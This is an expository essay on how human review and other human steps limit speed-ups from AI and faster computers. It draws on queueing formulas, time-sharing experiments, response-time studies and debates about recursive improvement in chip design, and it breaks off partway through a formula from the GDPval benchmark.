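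The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which dates from the early 1930s, gives the average wait when tasks arrive at random and one reviewer takes them one at a time:

W = a E[S²] / (2(1 − u))

Here *a* is the number of tasks that arrive per hour, *S* is the time in hours that the reviewer spends on a task, and E[*S*²] is the average of *S*². The utilisation *u* is the share of the reviewer's time that the work takes up, which equals *a* multiplied by the average of *S*.

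If every review takes exactly 1 hour and 0.5 tasks arrive per hour, the average wait before a review starts is half an hour. The wait rises to 2 hours at 0.8 tasks an hour, 4.5 hours at 0.9 and 9.5 hours at 0.95. A backlog forms whenever several tasks happen to arrive close together, and the reviewer can reduce it only in the time that new tasks don't take up. That time averages 12 minutes an hour at 0.8 tasks an hour and only 3 minutes at 0.95.

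Faster agents can make each job take longer. Suppose a firm has one reviewer and four agents, and each agent takes 5 hours per task and then immediately starts another. Together the agents produce 0.8 tasks an hour, and a task takes 8 hours on average: 5 of machine work, 2 of waiting for review and 1 of review. If the agents become 20 per cent faster, they produce 0.96 tasks an hour. Machine work then takes 50 minutes less per task, but the average wait rises to 12 hours, so the whole job takes about 17 hours. If the agents were 25 per cent faster, tasks would arrive as quickly as the reviewer could handle them and the backlog would keep growing.

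The firm can prevent this by telling the agents to stop when too much finished work is waiting. Latency then stays under control, but throughput can't exceed the reviewer's one task an hour.

Tasks wait longer for review when they arrive irregularly. For example, agents that all work through the night may deliver their tasks together in the morning. In an approximation that allows for irregular arrivals, uneven gaps between arrivals affect the average wait as much as uneven review times do. If an average of 0.8 tasks arrive each hour and each takes one hour to review, doubling the standard deviation of the gaps raises the average wait from 2 hours to about 8.

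### When AI saves work and lengthens the wait

The formula contains the average of *S*² because long tasks add disproportionately to waiting time. A 4-hour task delays more tasks than a 1-hour task does, and delays each of them for longer.

Suppose a team handles insurance claims by hand, each taking exactly 1 hour, and 0.8 claims arrive per hour. The average wait is 2.0 hours. An AI system then starts drafting the decisions. Nine in ten drafts need only a half-hour review, but one in ten contains a mistake that takes another 3.5 hours to fix, for a total of 4 hours. The average work per claim falls to 0.85 hours, and utilisation falls from 80 to 68 per cent. But the average of *S*², the square of the time per claim, rises from 1 to 1.825, which raises the average wait to 2.3 hours.

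Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, call this effect the "variance wedge" and work out when it occurs. AI shortens the wait only if it lowers this ratio:

E[S²] / (1 − u)

In the claims example, the ratio rises from 5.0 to 5.7, so the wait gets longer. The busier the team, the more the 15 per cent saving in average work helps, because it leaves more time to clear the backlog. When more than about 0.85 claims arrive an hour, AI shortens the wait. At 0.9 claims an hour, the wait is 4.5 hours by hand and 3.5 hours with AI.

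Bartolucci and Vivo's own example assumes a half-hour review and undetected mistakes in 15 per cent of cases. The average work per task is again 0.85 hours, and AI starts to shorten waits when tasks arrive at a rate of 0.76 an hour. Below that rate, AI saves the team time on the average task but makes customers wait longer. When all tasks are alike, waits are shortest if the team sends either every task or none through the AI system.

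The size of the effect depends on the model's simplifying assumption that a review and any later correction take up one uninterrupted block of the team's time. In practice, a mistake may come to light only weeks later, and correcting it is then a separate 3.5-hour task. If such corrections arrive at random in the claims example, each task waits 1.8 hours on average. One claim in ten waits twice, so the average wait per claim is about 2.0 hours, the same as without AI despite the saving in work.

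For a team that can't keep up, the average amount of work matters more. If 1.1 one-hour claims arrive per hour, the backlog grows without limit. At 0.85 hours per claim with AI, the team can keep up by sending at least 61 per cent of claims through the system. If 1.2 arrive, even sending all of them isn't enough. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI can relieve an overloaded team only if the following holds:

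review time + chance of a missed mistake × correction time < time to do the task by hand

In the claims example, the left side is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5, or 0.85 hours. If the reviewer missed a mistake in 15 per cent of claims instead of 10, the total would rise to slightly over an hour. The AI system would then add to the team's work, even if it drafted each decision in a second.

These conditions are hard to check. The rare, long corrections affect waits the most, and an organisation has to follow its work for a long time to count them. If customers or another department deal with the mistakes, the corrections never appear in the team's records and AI looks better than it is. Bartolucci and Vivo chose their numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and they treat the reviewers as a single team whose workload doesn't respond to long waits. Their model makes the effect credible but doesn't show how often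 it occurs.

### Less checking under pressure

So far each task has received the review it needs, however long the queue. Reviewers under pressure can also check less. Bartolucci and Vivo model a reviewer who glances at a draft, estimates the risk that it contains a mistake and decides how long to spend on it. Careful reading catches mistakes but delays every task behind this one. The reviewer does best to let a draft through unread if its estimated risk is below a threshold:

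threshold = θ / (κK)

Here *θ* is the loss from the delay that an extra hour of review causes, *K* is the loss from a missed mistake, and *κ* measures how quickly review finds mistakes. As the queue gets longer, *θ* rises, which raises the threshold. The reviewer lets more drafts through unread and spends less time on the others.

In one example, the reviewer lets drafts through unread if their estimated risk of a mistake is below about 11 per cent. When risky drafts become more common, each needs more attention, the queue lengthens and the threshold rises to 33 per cent. Drafts with nearly a one-in-three chance of a mistake then go through unread, although the team is busy only 62 per cent of the time. The reviewer reads less because reading delays other work, not because of carelessness or overconfidence in the AI system. The threshold also depends on who bears the loss. An organisation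 that counts only its own losses will set *K* too low when mistakes mainly hurt its customers, and will check less than they would want.

According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), the number of outputs multiplied by the time a proper review takes must not exceed the reviewers' available time. If it persistently does, oversight becomes nominal, although the reviewers are still responsible for any mistakes. As evidence, the paper cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

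Shorter reviews would also keep waits down. Faster agents might then leave a firm with the same waiting times and more accepted work, but with fewer mistakes caught. The firm would see the steady waits and extra accepted work in its records long before it saw the missed mistakes.

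## Batch computing, time-sharing and response time

By 1960, calculation took up almost none of the time people needed to get an answer from a computer. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) illustrated this with a commander who tries to direct a battle by computer. The commander formulates a problem one day and spends the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program (turn it into machine instructions) and 47 seconds to calculate the answer. The battle is over before the commander gets the result, a 20-foot sheet of numbers that only suggests a tactic to try in a further simulation.

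If the whole cycle takes seven days, the calculation accounts for less than 0.01 per cent of it. A computer that assembled and calculated instantly would save 5 minutes and 47 seconds, making the cycle 1.0006 times as fast.

That figure assumes that only this one job gets faster. Some of the week was probably spent waiting for the computer rather than for a person, and a processor that ran everybody's jobs faster would shorten that wait. If the queue disappeared, the commander would have the numbers after two days instead of seven, or 3.5 times as fast. But each new question would still take a day to formulate and a day to program, and Licklider complained that people often don't know the right question until they have seen some answers.

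In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider had also tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs and telling an assistant how to plot them. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours making their results comparable, and then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds.

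He was his own only subject, which he knew was an inadequate sample, and he found that the main thing he did was keep records. He hoped his pattern wasn't typical but feared it was. The 85 per cent figure is anecdotal, but it usefully illustrates that a person may be spending most of a human step on work that a machine could do.

If machines had done all this preparation ten times faster, Licklider's work would have gone 4.3 times faster, and insights and decisions would have risen from 15 to 64 per cent of his working time. Even with instant preparation, his work would have gone only 6.7 times faster, because the insights and decisions would still have taken him as long as before.

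In practice the gain on the same work would have been smaller, because telling an assistant what to plot is a way of setting direction, and someone would have to tell a machine too. But Licklider admitted that he had chosen problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible. With a faster assistant he would have attempted different ones, much as Gustafson's engineers chose finer grids. He expected people to keep setting goals and judging results during an interim that might last 10, 15 or 500 years.

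### The speed mismatch

Licklider saw a "speed mismatch" between people and computers. A large computer was too fast and too expensive to work with one person at a time, because it would stand idle whenever that person stopped to think.

Most computer centres avoided the idle time with *batch processing*. Users handed in their programs, the computer ran them one after another, and the users collected the output later. The delay, or turnaround time, ranged from minutes to more than a week. The computer was rarely idle, but users had to wait for another run after every mistake.

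*Time-sharing* let many people use one computer at once, each at a separate terminal. The System Development Corporation ran a system in California that gave each active program a fraction of a second of processing in turn and skipped any program with nothing to process. A user could therefore think for as long as needed without wasting computer time.

If a user thinks for 30 seconds between commands, and each command takes half a second of processing, that user keeps the computer busy less than 2 per cent of the time. In principle, 61 such users could share the computer, raising throughput to up to 61 times that of one user without anyone thinking faster. This is the fan-out formula with the computer in the operator's place.

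Batch processing also kept the computer busy, often with less overhead, because the computer spent no time switching between users. Cluff (1969), in *Principles of Time Sharing*, distinguishes two purposes of time-sharing. The version Christopher Strachey presented at a UNESCO conference in 1959 was meant to get the most out of the machine's parts, and was not directly concerned with what an individual user wanted to do. But by the late 1950s, batch systems weren't meeting some people's needs, and time-sharing attracted these people because it could give them an answer in seconds or minutes instead of hours or days.

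### Batch against time-sharing

Critics of time-sharing doubted that it would save even the users' time. They expected programmers with easy access to the computer to grow careless and run programs without first checking them at a desk.

*Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1966) describes two of the first controlled tests. In the main one, 12 programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote two programs, one to interpret algebraic equations and one to find the only path through a maze. They debugged one program at a time-sharing terminal and the other under simulated batch conditions, in which they gave written instructions to a staff member and got the output two hours later.

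The algebra program took an average of 34.5 hours to debug with time-sharing and 50.2 with batch. The maze program took 4.0 hours with time-sharing and 12.3 with batch. The difference in hours was statistically significant only after the researchers transformed the scores and adjusted for each programmer's coding speed. Programmers used more processor time with time-sharing, 1,266 seconds against 907 on the algebra program, although this difference could have been due to chance.

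The hours included the turnaround time. The gap of 15.7 hours on the algebra program equals about eight two-hour waits, and the gap of 8.3 hours on the maze equals about four. Waiting alone could explain the whole result, even if nobody worked faster between waits. Sackman and colleagues themselves point out in the 1968 version that the gap might disappear as turnaround time approaches zero.

Their second experiment suggested otherwise. Nine trainees debugged two easier programs, and in the batch-like condition they had to leave the terminal after each run. They usually waited only minutes to get back on, yet their average debugging time was 9.6 hours, compared with 5.0 hours for those who could stay. This difference was considerably larger than the time spent waiting. One explanation is that programmers who have to leave lose track of what they were doing and must "warm up" again. But the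 trainees in both conditions used a programming language designed for interactive work, which put the batch-like condition at a disadvantage.

In *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, Butler Lampson objected that the main experiment measured one peculiar system. Programmers who changed a single line had to recompile the entire program, which took 10 or 15 minutes at the terminal, whereas newer systems needed about 10 seconds. The supposedly interactive system often behaved like a batch system with a short turnaround. Lampson also thought the sample was too small and the programmers too varied for the figures to give more than a qualitative indication.

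The differences between programmers were large. One needed 170 hours to debug the algebra program and another needed 6. In *Programmer Variability*, Dickey argues that quoting ratios this large as differences in performance among programmers is a misinterpretation, because they mix the two conditions. Within either condition, the slowest programmer took at most 14 times as long as the fastest. Even a 14-fold difference is far larger than the effect the experiment was trying to detect.

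Sackman (AFIPS conference proceedings, 1968) reviewed five experiments with a total of 212 participants. Twelve were experienced programmers, and nearly all the others were students or trainees.

| Participants | Batch turnaround | Time with batch | Time with time-sharing or fast turnaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 trainees | Minutes | 9.6 hours | 5.0 hours |
| 60 students running a simulated building firm | 6 to 10 hours | 19.3 hours | 15.5 hours |
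| 12 experienced programmers | 2 hours | 31.2 hours | 19.3 hours |
| 4 students | Not reported | 46 hours | 95 hours |
| 127 students | Usually hours | 3.7 days | 3.0 days |

The median ratio is 1.2 to 1 in favour of time-sharing, a saving of about 17 per cent, though Sackman's text gives roughly 25 per cent. The last row seems not to belong with the others, because it measures days until the work was finished. The students in that row spent slightly longer preparing their programs when turnaround was fast. Using preparation time instead would leave the median at 1.2.

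The four students in the fourth row spent twice as much of their own time with time-sharing as with batch, but finished in 29.5 days instead of 46. They had more experience with batch and kept their batch habits at the terminal, so their results are a poor test of time-sharing, but they do show that latency can fall while human effort rises. The students ran more than twice as many compilations with time-sharing, and each one gave them output to look at.

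In the simulated building firm, students with time-sharing also made about 16 per cent more profit and wrote reports that showed a better grasp of the problem. This suggests they used some of the faster access to do better work, which would not show up in hours alone.

Sackman (1973), in *Real-World Experimentation Comparing Time-Sharing and Batch Processing in Teaching Computer Science*, summarises the largest comparison, a later Air Force Academy experiment in which 415 cadets solved 12 class problems using the same computer and language. Elapsed time was equal in the two modes, and batch needed fewer runs. Batch was easier for beginners with well-defined problems, while time-sharing suited skilled users with open-ended ones. This fits Licklider's view that someone who can think a problem through in advance doesn't need a conversation with the computer. For such problems, the wait for output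 may matter little because the next step doesn't depend much on it.

Together, these experiments are decent evidence that people finish some kinds of work sooner when they don't have to wait hours for a result, but weak evidence that the work they do between waits gets faster.

### Response times below a second

Once terminals were common, engineers could directly measure how long users worked between waits. The computer's response time runs from when the user enters a command until the result appears, and the user's own time runs from then until the next command. Designers had long treated a response of up to two seconds as good enough because they assumed that users spent the wait thinking about their next step.

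Walter Doherty and Arvind Thadhani (1982) disputed this in a brief for their employer, IBM. They report that programmers themselves took less time when the computer responded faster. The last column of the table gives the rate Amdahl's formula would predict if the user's time had stayed at 17 seconds.

| Computer's response (seconds) | User's own time (seconds) | Commands per hour | Commands per hour if the user's time were fixed |
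|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 17.0 | 180 | 180 |
| 2.0 | 15.3 | 208 | 189 |
| 1.0 | 13.3 | 252 | 200 |
| 0.6 | 12.3 | 279 | 205 |
| 0.3 | 9.4 | 371 | 208 |

If the human step had stayed at 17 seconds, even an instant response would have given a speed-up of only 1.18. The measured speed-up was 2.06. Each command took 10.3 seconds less, of which 2.7 seconds came from the computer's faster response and 7.6 from users taking less time.

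Doherty and a colleague, Richard Kelisky, had offered an explanation in 1979. People hold a short sequence of actions in mind, and a delay disrupts it, so they have to work out again what they were about to do. On this account, users spent some of the 17 seconds recovering from the previous wait rather than thinking about the next step.

Although the computer answered ten times faster, users still completed only about twice as many commands. The human share of the cycle rose from 85 to 97 per cent because the computer's time had fallen by a larger proportion than the user's. Unless users sped up again, eliminating the last 0.3 seconds of response time would have raised the rate only from 371 to 383 commands an hour.

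However, a command isn't a fixed amount of work. Users with a fast system might split their work into smaller commands, each needing less thought. The brief also describes no random assignment of response times, so people may have been doing heavier work, with more output to read, during the slow periods. Either would make users' own time per command fall when the system was faster, without anyone getting more done.

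Evidence from the US National Institutes of Health partly answers the first worry. As the number of simultaneous users rose from 300 to nearly 400, the average response time rose to 4 seconds and the average session lengthened from 32 minutes to 48. Sessions still contained about 90 commands each. The extra 16 minutes come to nearly 11 seconds per command, and the slower response can explain at most 4 of those seconds. Each session also included two batch jobs, which may explain some of the rest if they ran more slowly.

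IBM's other tests are harder to interpret. Engineers at one laboratory laid out the wiring of a circuit card in 66 minutes instead of 82 when response time fell from 0.6 to 0.25 seconds. But engineers at such graphics terminals could enter thousands of commands an hour, so the shorter waits alone might account for the 16 minutes saved. In another test, five staff who forecast the demand for electronic parts went from 99 database transactions an hour to 336. Doherty and Thadhani call this an increase of 339 per cent, but it is 239 per cent, or 3.4 times the old rate. The time the staff themselves spent on each transaction must have fallen by about two-thirds, but the test lasted only half a day, and people can work faster for a few hours than they would over a year.

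At IBM's centre in Portsmouth, England, a team with faster responses needed 39 per cent less programmer time than the centre had estimated. Quality assurance found less than half as many faults, relative to program size, as in the team's previous project. These measures are closer to what an employer cares about, but they come from one team on one project. The team's members also had a terminal each, and the managers had set out to test the effect of faster responses.

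IBM sold computers, and the brief presents faster response as a reason to buy bigger ones. An in-house study can show that the machine's delays partly cause the pauses in routine work at a terminal, but it can't show that faster response helps people reach difficult judgements sooner. The economic argument had changed since 1960, when Licklider worried about an expensive computer waiting for a person. The Institutes put the monthly cost of the slower sessions at $900,000, 15 times the extra cost of a processor that would fix the problem.

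### What got shorter

In his 1984 review *Response Time and Display Rate in Human Performance with Computers*, Ben Shneiderman agrees that users adopt the system's pace and become more productive as response times fall. But error rates increase when responses are too fast or too slow. Users in a hurry may plan badly and misread what they see. Shneiderman also warns that thinking time is hard to measure, because people plan while reading, typing and waiting.

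Two experiments in the review concern reading, which is a large part of checking anything. In one, 24 people took a lesson on a screen that displayed text at different speeds. They finished sooner at 60 characters a second than at 10 or 15 but made more mistakes, apparently because they tried to keep up with text that appeared faster than they could comfortably read. In a second version, text that filled the screen within 2 or 3 seconds led to fewer mistakes than text displayed at 18 characters a second, perhaps because it appeared too fast for anyone to try to keep pace.

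In the other experiment, 36 experienced users searched for information on displays that showed text at either 120 or 240 characters a second. Doubling the speed made no significant difference to how long they took, apparently because they were limited by how fast they could read.

The time taken by the human step in computing was not fixed. The wait for a turn at the machine fell from days to seconds, computers took over much of the plotting and calculating that Licklider did by hand, and at least some users spent less time recovering their train of thought between commands. None of these studies shows a comparable fall in the time it takes to read a result carefully or decide what to do about it.

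If the engineer who spends 4 hours reviewing the billing program keeps running checks and waiting for results, a faster computer could save more than the waiting time. It will save very little if the engineer spends most of those hours reading.

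## Faster computers in the hands of chip designers

Chip designers use computers to design the next generation of computers. A faster machine can therefore help produce one that is faster still, and the gains could compound even though the engineers think no faster. Moore's law describes a steady pace, with the number of transistors on a chip doubling at a regular interval, taken here to be 18 months. This may mean the effect is small, since a large one might be expected to make each generation arrive sooner than the last. But the pace could also stay steady despite a large effect if chips became harder to improve as the tools got better.

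### The Intel thought experiment

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed testing whether gains compound as you might test an investment, by adding some money and seeing whether it keeps raising the rate of earning. Someone who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year has a slightly higher income, but the income doesn't grow. If they instead reinvest 80 per cent of the payments at 5 per cent interest, their savings grow by 4 per cent a year.

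Yudkowsky imagined Intel's engineers having to use computers from 1998, or getting sealed ones from 2018 that revealed none of that year's knowledge. He expected the next doubling to take about 19 months with the 1998 computers and about 17 with the 2018 ones. He thought anyone who predicted a doubling every 1.8 months with the 2018 computers would be badly wrong.

These figures were guesses. Yudkowsky didn't work at Intel, and he invited anyone who did to correct him. He reasoned that the company probably spent far more on salaries and factories than on computing, so computing was unlikely to be holding the engineers up. Spending is a weak guide to what slows engineers down, because a step can be cheap but slow, and Intel couldn't have bought a 2018 processor in 2008 at any price.

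Amdahl's formula gives the share of the 18 months that each guess implies for the machine step. Ten years of 18-month doublings make a computer about 100 times as fast. For such a computer to save one month, the machine step must take about one month of the original 18, or 5.6 per cent. But with computers 100 times slower, that one month would become 100, and the next doubling would take nearly ten years. For the old computers to add only one month, the machine step would have to take about 7 hours of the 18 months.

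The two guesses are therefore compatible only if Intel could make up for slow computers in some other way. Yudkowsky suggested in the comments that Intel would link many old machines together, which would still cost only a tiny part of its income. The guess about faster computers is safer because it does not depend on that assumption.

### Replies from chip designers and others

One commenter answered that nobody could simulate the latest chips on machines from 1998. Yudkowsky accepts part of this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), noting that the largest processors at the time had over two billion transistors and that engineers could no longer design them without computers. But a step can be indispensable and still take up little of the total time, in which case making the computers faster would help very little, even if losing them could be disastrous.

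The most detailed comment on *Sustained Strong Recursion* came from someone called Jed, who had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering (developing the methods factories use to make chips). Jed doubted that Intel could generally replace fast processors with many slow ones, because few people could write software that ran well on large numbers of them.

Jed also described how computing power sped up the engineers' work. The slowest signal paths limit how fast a chip can run, and engineers find these paths by simulating the chip's physics. A better simulation lets them leave smaller safety margins. A colleague also wrote software to watch a working chip through an electron microscope, and found manufacturing problems that nobody had been able to diagnose. Jed thought the rate of progress was probably close to proportional to computing power.

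In a later comment, Jed estimated that computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. But the manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, and developing a new process requires physical experiments, many of which wouldn't speed up. Jed therefore assumed, "very conservatively", that process development would keep its old pace. Intel might then have used the extra computing for more radical designs. The chips would have become better, but the number of transistors on them wouldn't have doubled any sooner.

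Jed's cautious scenario leaves an even smaller gain in doubling time than Yudkowsky's one month. Jed also observed that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. Intel's designers had used their faster computers on larger designs. A designer could therefore turn out far more transistors without the next generation of chips arriving any earlier.

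According to Yudkowsky, the speed of individual processors stopped following its old trend in 2004, but transistor density was still on its trend in 2013. If chip design had depended on ever-faster individual processors, the doublings in density should have slowed down. This is only a rough test, because Intel could also spread its calculations over more processors. Jed said programmers could by then do this efficiently with dozens of processors, and with hundreds for many calculations.

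Yudkowsky had cast Tim Tyler as the defender of the opposite view. Tyler denied making the remark attributed to him but defended the position. He agreed that Intel's chips had only minor direct effects on productivity inside Intel, but said they also help people elsewhere who write the software Intel uses, build its screens and keyboards, and put useful information on the internet. In his view, culture and machines have long been improving each other, and Moore's law is one result. He thought a fair test would take ten years of computing progress away from everyone, which would probably delay the next doubling by far more than a month.

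This is a good objection to the size of Yudkowsky's estimate, but the human step remains because the people who write design software and build screens also think at human speed. Counting the rest of the economy adds human steps that faster computers can't shorten, as well as machine steps that they can.

### More research for each doubling

Yudkowsky notes that Intel also put exponentially more research hours and inflation-adjusted money into successive generations of processors to keep up the pace. Each doubling therefore took more human work than the last, even though the engineers had much better tools. Their productivity rose if measured in computing power instead of doublings, because computing power grew faster than the investment.

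Better tools may have contributed little, with the extra staff doing most to sustain the pace, or they may have contributed a great deal while each doubling became harder. To tell which, we would need to know how hard each doubling would have been with the old tools, and nobody can observe that directly. Yudkowsky also raises the possibility that Intel adjusted its research spending to deliver the doublings the industry expected, in which case the steady 18-month pace would partly reflect a business decision.

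Intel also did not double its research staff to get new chips twice as fast. This would have been difficult but possible, since research cost it about 17 per cent of sales. Yudkowsky infers that Intel expected most of its future gains to come from discoveries that had to build on earlier ones, so a larger staff could not make them all at once. Carl Shulman, commenting on a draft, suggested that Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere, which supports Tyler's wider view of the process.

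Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, argues that nobody can say how many times faster hardware design has become in forty years, because the chips, the teams, the technology and the standards for accepting a design all changed together. People did shorten particular steps. From the 1980s, programs could automatically check a design against rules that engineers had written down. Later tools could generate a whole family of related circuits from one description, and one group used them to produce eleven chip designs for manufacture in five years. This shows that the approach is practical, but not how much time it saved, because there was no comparable project without it.

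### Engineers who run on their own chips

For contrast, Yudkowsky's 2008 essay imagines engineers who are software running on the chips they design, so every faster chip makes them think faster. He calls this unrealistic, since it requires robots, sensors, factories and the rest of the economy to speed up along with the engineers.

Let *t* be calendar time and *y* the time the engineers experience. With human engineers the two are the same, and computer speed grows exponentially, as *e* to the power *t* in suitable units. Yudkowsky assumes that progress depends on how long engineers have worked, as they experience it, so for software engineers the speed is *e* to the power *y*. That speed is also the rate at which they experience time:

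dy/dt = e^y

Dividing both sides by *e*^*y* and integrating gives the solution, in which *C* is a constant set by the starting point:

y = −ln(C − t)

Computer speed is then 1 / (*C* − *t*), which becomes infinite when *t* reaches *C*. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes 9 months, and the third takes 4.5. The sum 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … never exceeds 36, so in theory the rate of progress becomes infinite after 36 months. This assumes that the engineers move to new chips only after each full doubling. If their speed rose continuously, as in the equation, the rate would become infinite after 26 months.

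Giving these engineers chips from six doublings ahead would make progress 64 times as fast, so a problem that took them ten years of thought would take only about eight weeks in the outside world. Yudkowsky acknowledges that physical limits would stop the growth well before it became infinite. By contrast, he expected even ten years' worth of extra computer speed to save Intel only about a month.

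The economist Robin Hanson replied that the model was "extremely stark" and left out things that even the simplest standard growth models usually include. Those models normally include equipment and labour, and a shortage of either could slow progress however fast the engineers thought. Hanson also pointed out that growth need not accelerate just because several things each help the next to grow in a loop. In a later paper, Yudkowsky conceded that the numbers may be wrong but maintained that faster engineers should make faster progress than human ones. His claim is reasonable, but how much faster they would progress depends on whether anything the model leaves out stays slow.

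By 2013 Yudkowsky thought that software engineers of this kind would soon be waiting for robot hands to carry out their experiments. He suggests that how fully a field uses its equipment is a rough sign of what limits it. Most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which means that people are the limit, while astronomers schedule every minute of telescope time because telescopes are the limit. Once instruments became the limit, money would go into faster ones, but building instruments takes longer than rewriting software. Partly for that reason, he no longer expected Moore's law to matter much to self-improving AI, and current models of self-improving AI also focus on software.

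Keeping even a small part of each cycle at human speed changes the outcome. Suppose that 10 per cent of the original 18 months, or 1.8 months, goes on human decisions and approvals, and that the other 16.2 months of work takes half as long after each doubling. The first cycle still takes 18 months, the second takes 1.8 + 8.1, or 9.9, and the third takes 1.8 + 4.05, or about 5.9. Later cycles approach a minimum of 1.8 months. By month 36, when computer speed becomes infinite in the original example, the computers have doubled in speed only three times. The table compares other human shares.

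| Share of the first cycle at human speed | First three cycles (months) | Shortest possible cycle (months) | Doublings in 54 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 18, 18, 18 | 18 | 3 |
| 50 per cent | 18, 13.5, 11.3 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 per cent | 18, 9.9, 5.9 | 1.8 | 12 |
| 1 per cent | 18, 9.1, 4.6 | 0.18 | 102 |
| None | 18, 9, 4.5 | 0 | No limit |

If 10 per cent of the work stays at human speed, the growth rate eventually reaches ten times its old level and stays there instead of continuing to rise. This is the limit from Amdahl's formula, applied to a growth rate instead of a single job. Computer speed would then double every 1.8 months instead of every 18, so computers would become about 1,000 times faster in the time one doubling used to take.

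The example assumes that the time people need stays at 1.8 months however complicated the chips become. If it grew by 10 per cent with every doubling, the shortest cycle would take 3.4 months, and after about 25 doublings a cycle would take 18 months again. Slow physical steps would also limit how short a cycle could be. According to a 2021 industry account that Wang cites, making a finished wafer took about 12 weeks on average. If each doubling needed one such production run, every cycle would take at least 2.8 months, even if no human approval were needed.

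### Engelbart's tools for toolmakers

Earlier in the same debate, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2013) later published as a book, Hanson imagined a company whose tools helped it build better tools so quickly that it could more or less take over the world. Douglas Engelbart, who led a computer laboratory in the 1960s, had come closest to this of anyone Hanson knew of. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed about 1,000 computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart never claimed that his team could get ahead of the rest of the world, but Hanson asked what odds an observer should have given it of doing so.

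Like Licklider, Engelbart wanted computers to help people think. Nielsen (2015) quotes his aim of improving people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. Engelbart expressly excluded "isolated clever tricks". Tools that achieved his aim would have shortened the human step, including the one in making further tools.

Yudkowsky's answer was that the tools helped with less of the work than they seemed to. Editing on a screen is much easier than retyping a page, but it doesn't help anyone think of a better argument. If struggling with the typewriter takes up only a tenth as much of a writer's effort as Engelbart believed, an expected gain of 20 per cent becomes 2 per cent. If a 50 per cent gain in productivity led to a further 10 per cent and then to 1 per cent more, the team would end up about 67 per cent more productive and stay near that level.

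A small team also relies on technology it didn't make. If it produces only 1 per cent of the progress it depends on, making the team 50 per cent more productive speeds up that progress by 0.5 per cent. Engelbart could have pulled ahead only if his tools had sped up the work of the thousands of engineers elsewhere who made the rest, and if he had kept the benefit to himself.

Yudkowsky said that modern computers made an office worker only 10 per cent more productive than in 1950. Hanson doubted this, and Yudkowsky replied that he meant only the part of the gain that goes into making still better tools. Neither had measured it. Engelbart's laboratory is also a poor test, because its best ideas spread through the work of other people, and a record of his own team's achievements would miss any speed-up those ideas produced elsewhere.

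### When AI writes the design

With Engelbart's tools, the engineer still had to work out the circuit. AI agents can now propose one by writing code that describes its intended behaviour. Wang considers a sequential job in which writing this code takes 20 per cent of the time. An AI system that writes the code 20 times as fast makes the whole job 1.235 times as fast, and an instant one would make it 1.25 times as fast. Wang uses the 20 per cent figure as an illustration and doesn't claim that it holds for real projects.

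The other 80 per cent isn't all human work either. In a second made-up example, writing takes 20 units of time, coordination and review take 10, and checks such as simulations and timing analysis take 70. The faster writer reduces the total from 100 to 81. If the firm can also show that a change affects only a quarter of the checks and that the other results still hold, the job takes 32.5 units, including 4 for keeping track of this, and is 3.08 times as fast as originally. Coordination and review then make up 31 per cent of the total, up from 10 per cent originally.

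A firm can't tell from the amount of changed code which checks to skip. A one-line change to a signal that reaches many parts of the chip can alter the timing across much of it, while a long rewrite may leave the circuit's behaviour unchanged. If a change affects everything, all the checks have to run again, and Wang's example then takes 85 units, slightly longer than without the record-keeping.

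Vendors of chip-design software report much larger gains. Wang cites a Synopsys report that one workflow reached checked circuit code up to 50 times faster, and a Cadence announcement that one round of checks had fallen from five weeks to under a day. These are the companies' own results for selected tasks, and neither measures the time to a finished chip. In Wang's middle scenario for the next few years, specifying and writing a design becomes four times faster and checking it becomes twice as fast. With much smaller gains in manufacturing and testing, the whole project, up to a tested chip, becomes 1.47 times faster. The overall speed-up is 1.16 times in the pessimistic scenario and 2.00 times in the optimistic one. All three scenarios use invented inputs, so they illustrate how gains at individual stages shrink over a whole project and are not forecasts.

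Manufacturing also changes how much checking is worthwhile. In the billing example, faster agents made it sensible to check less often, because redoing the work took less time. A chip that fails after manufacture may need another production run, and a faster agent doesn't shorten that run. In a vendor-sponsored survey from 2024 that Wang cites, only 14 per cent of chip projects reported success with the first version they manufactured.

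Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two extra weeks of checking reduce the chance of a failed chip from 50 to 30 per cent, and that each failure delays the chip by 20 weeks. The checks then prevent an average of four weeks of delay. Without them, the engineers would finish the design two weeks sooner but would get a working chip two weeks later on average.

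## Controlled experiments on people working with AI

Wang's chip examples use invented times for checking, but OpenAI has measured some real ones for office work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turn pieces of their own work into tasks, and compared AI models' attempts with human ones. Their speed calculations cover 220 tasks from 44 occupations. An expert took 404 minutes per task on average, and OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, so it was 90 times as fast.

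OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Why CxOs, enterprises need to follow OpenAI’s GDPval LLM benchmark*, said the best models worked at roughly 100 times the speed of experts, but that this figure left out the human oversight, iteration and integration that real use requires. The GDPval paper reports that expert graders took an average of 109 minutes to assess a draft.

In the simplest workflow the paper considers, an expert asks the model for one draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The average time is then:

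expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

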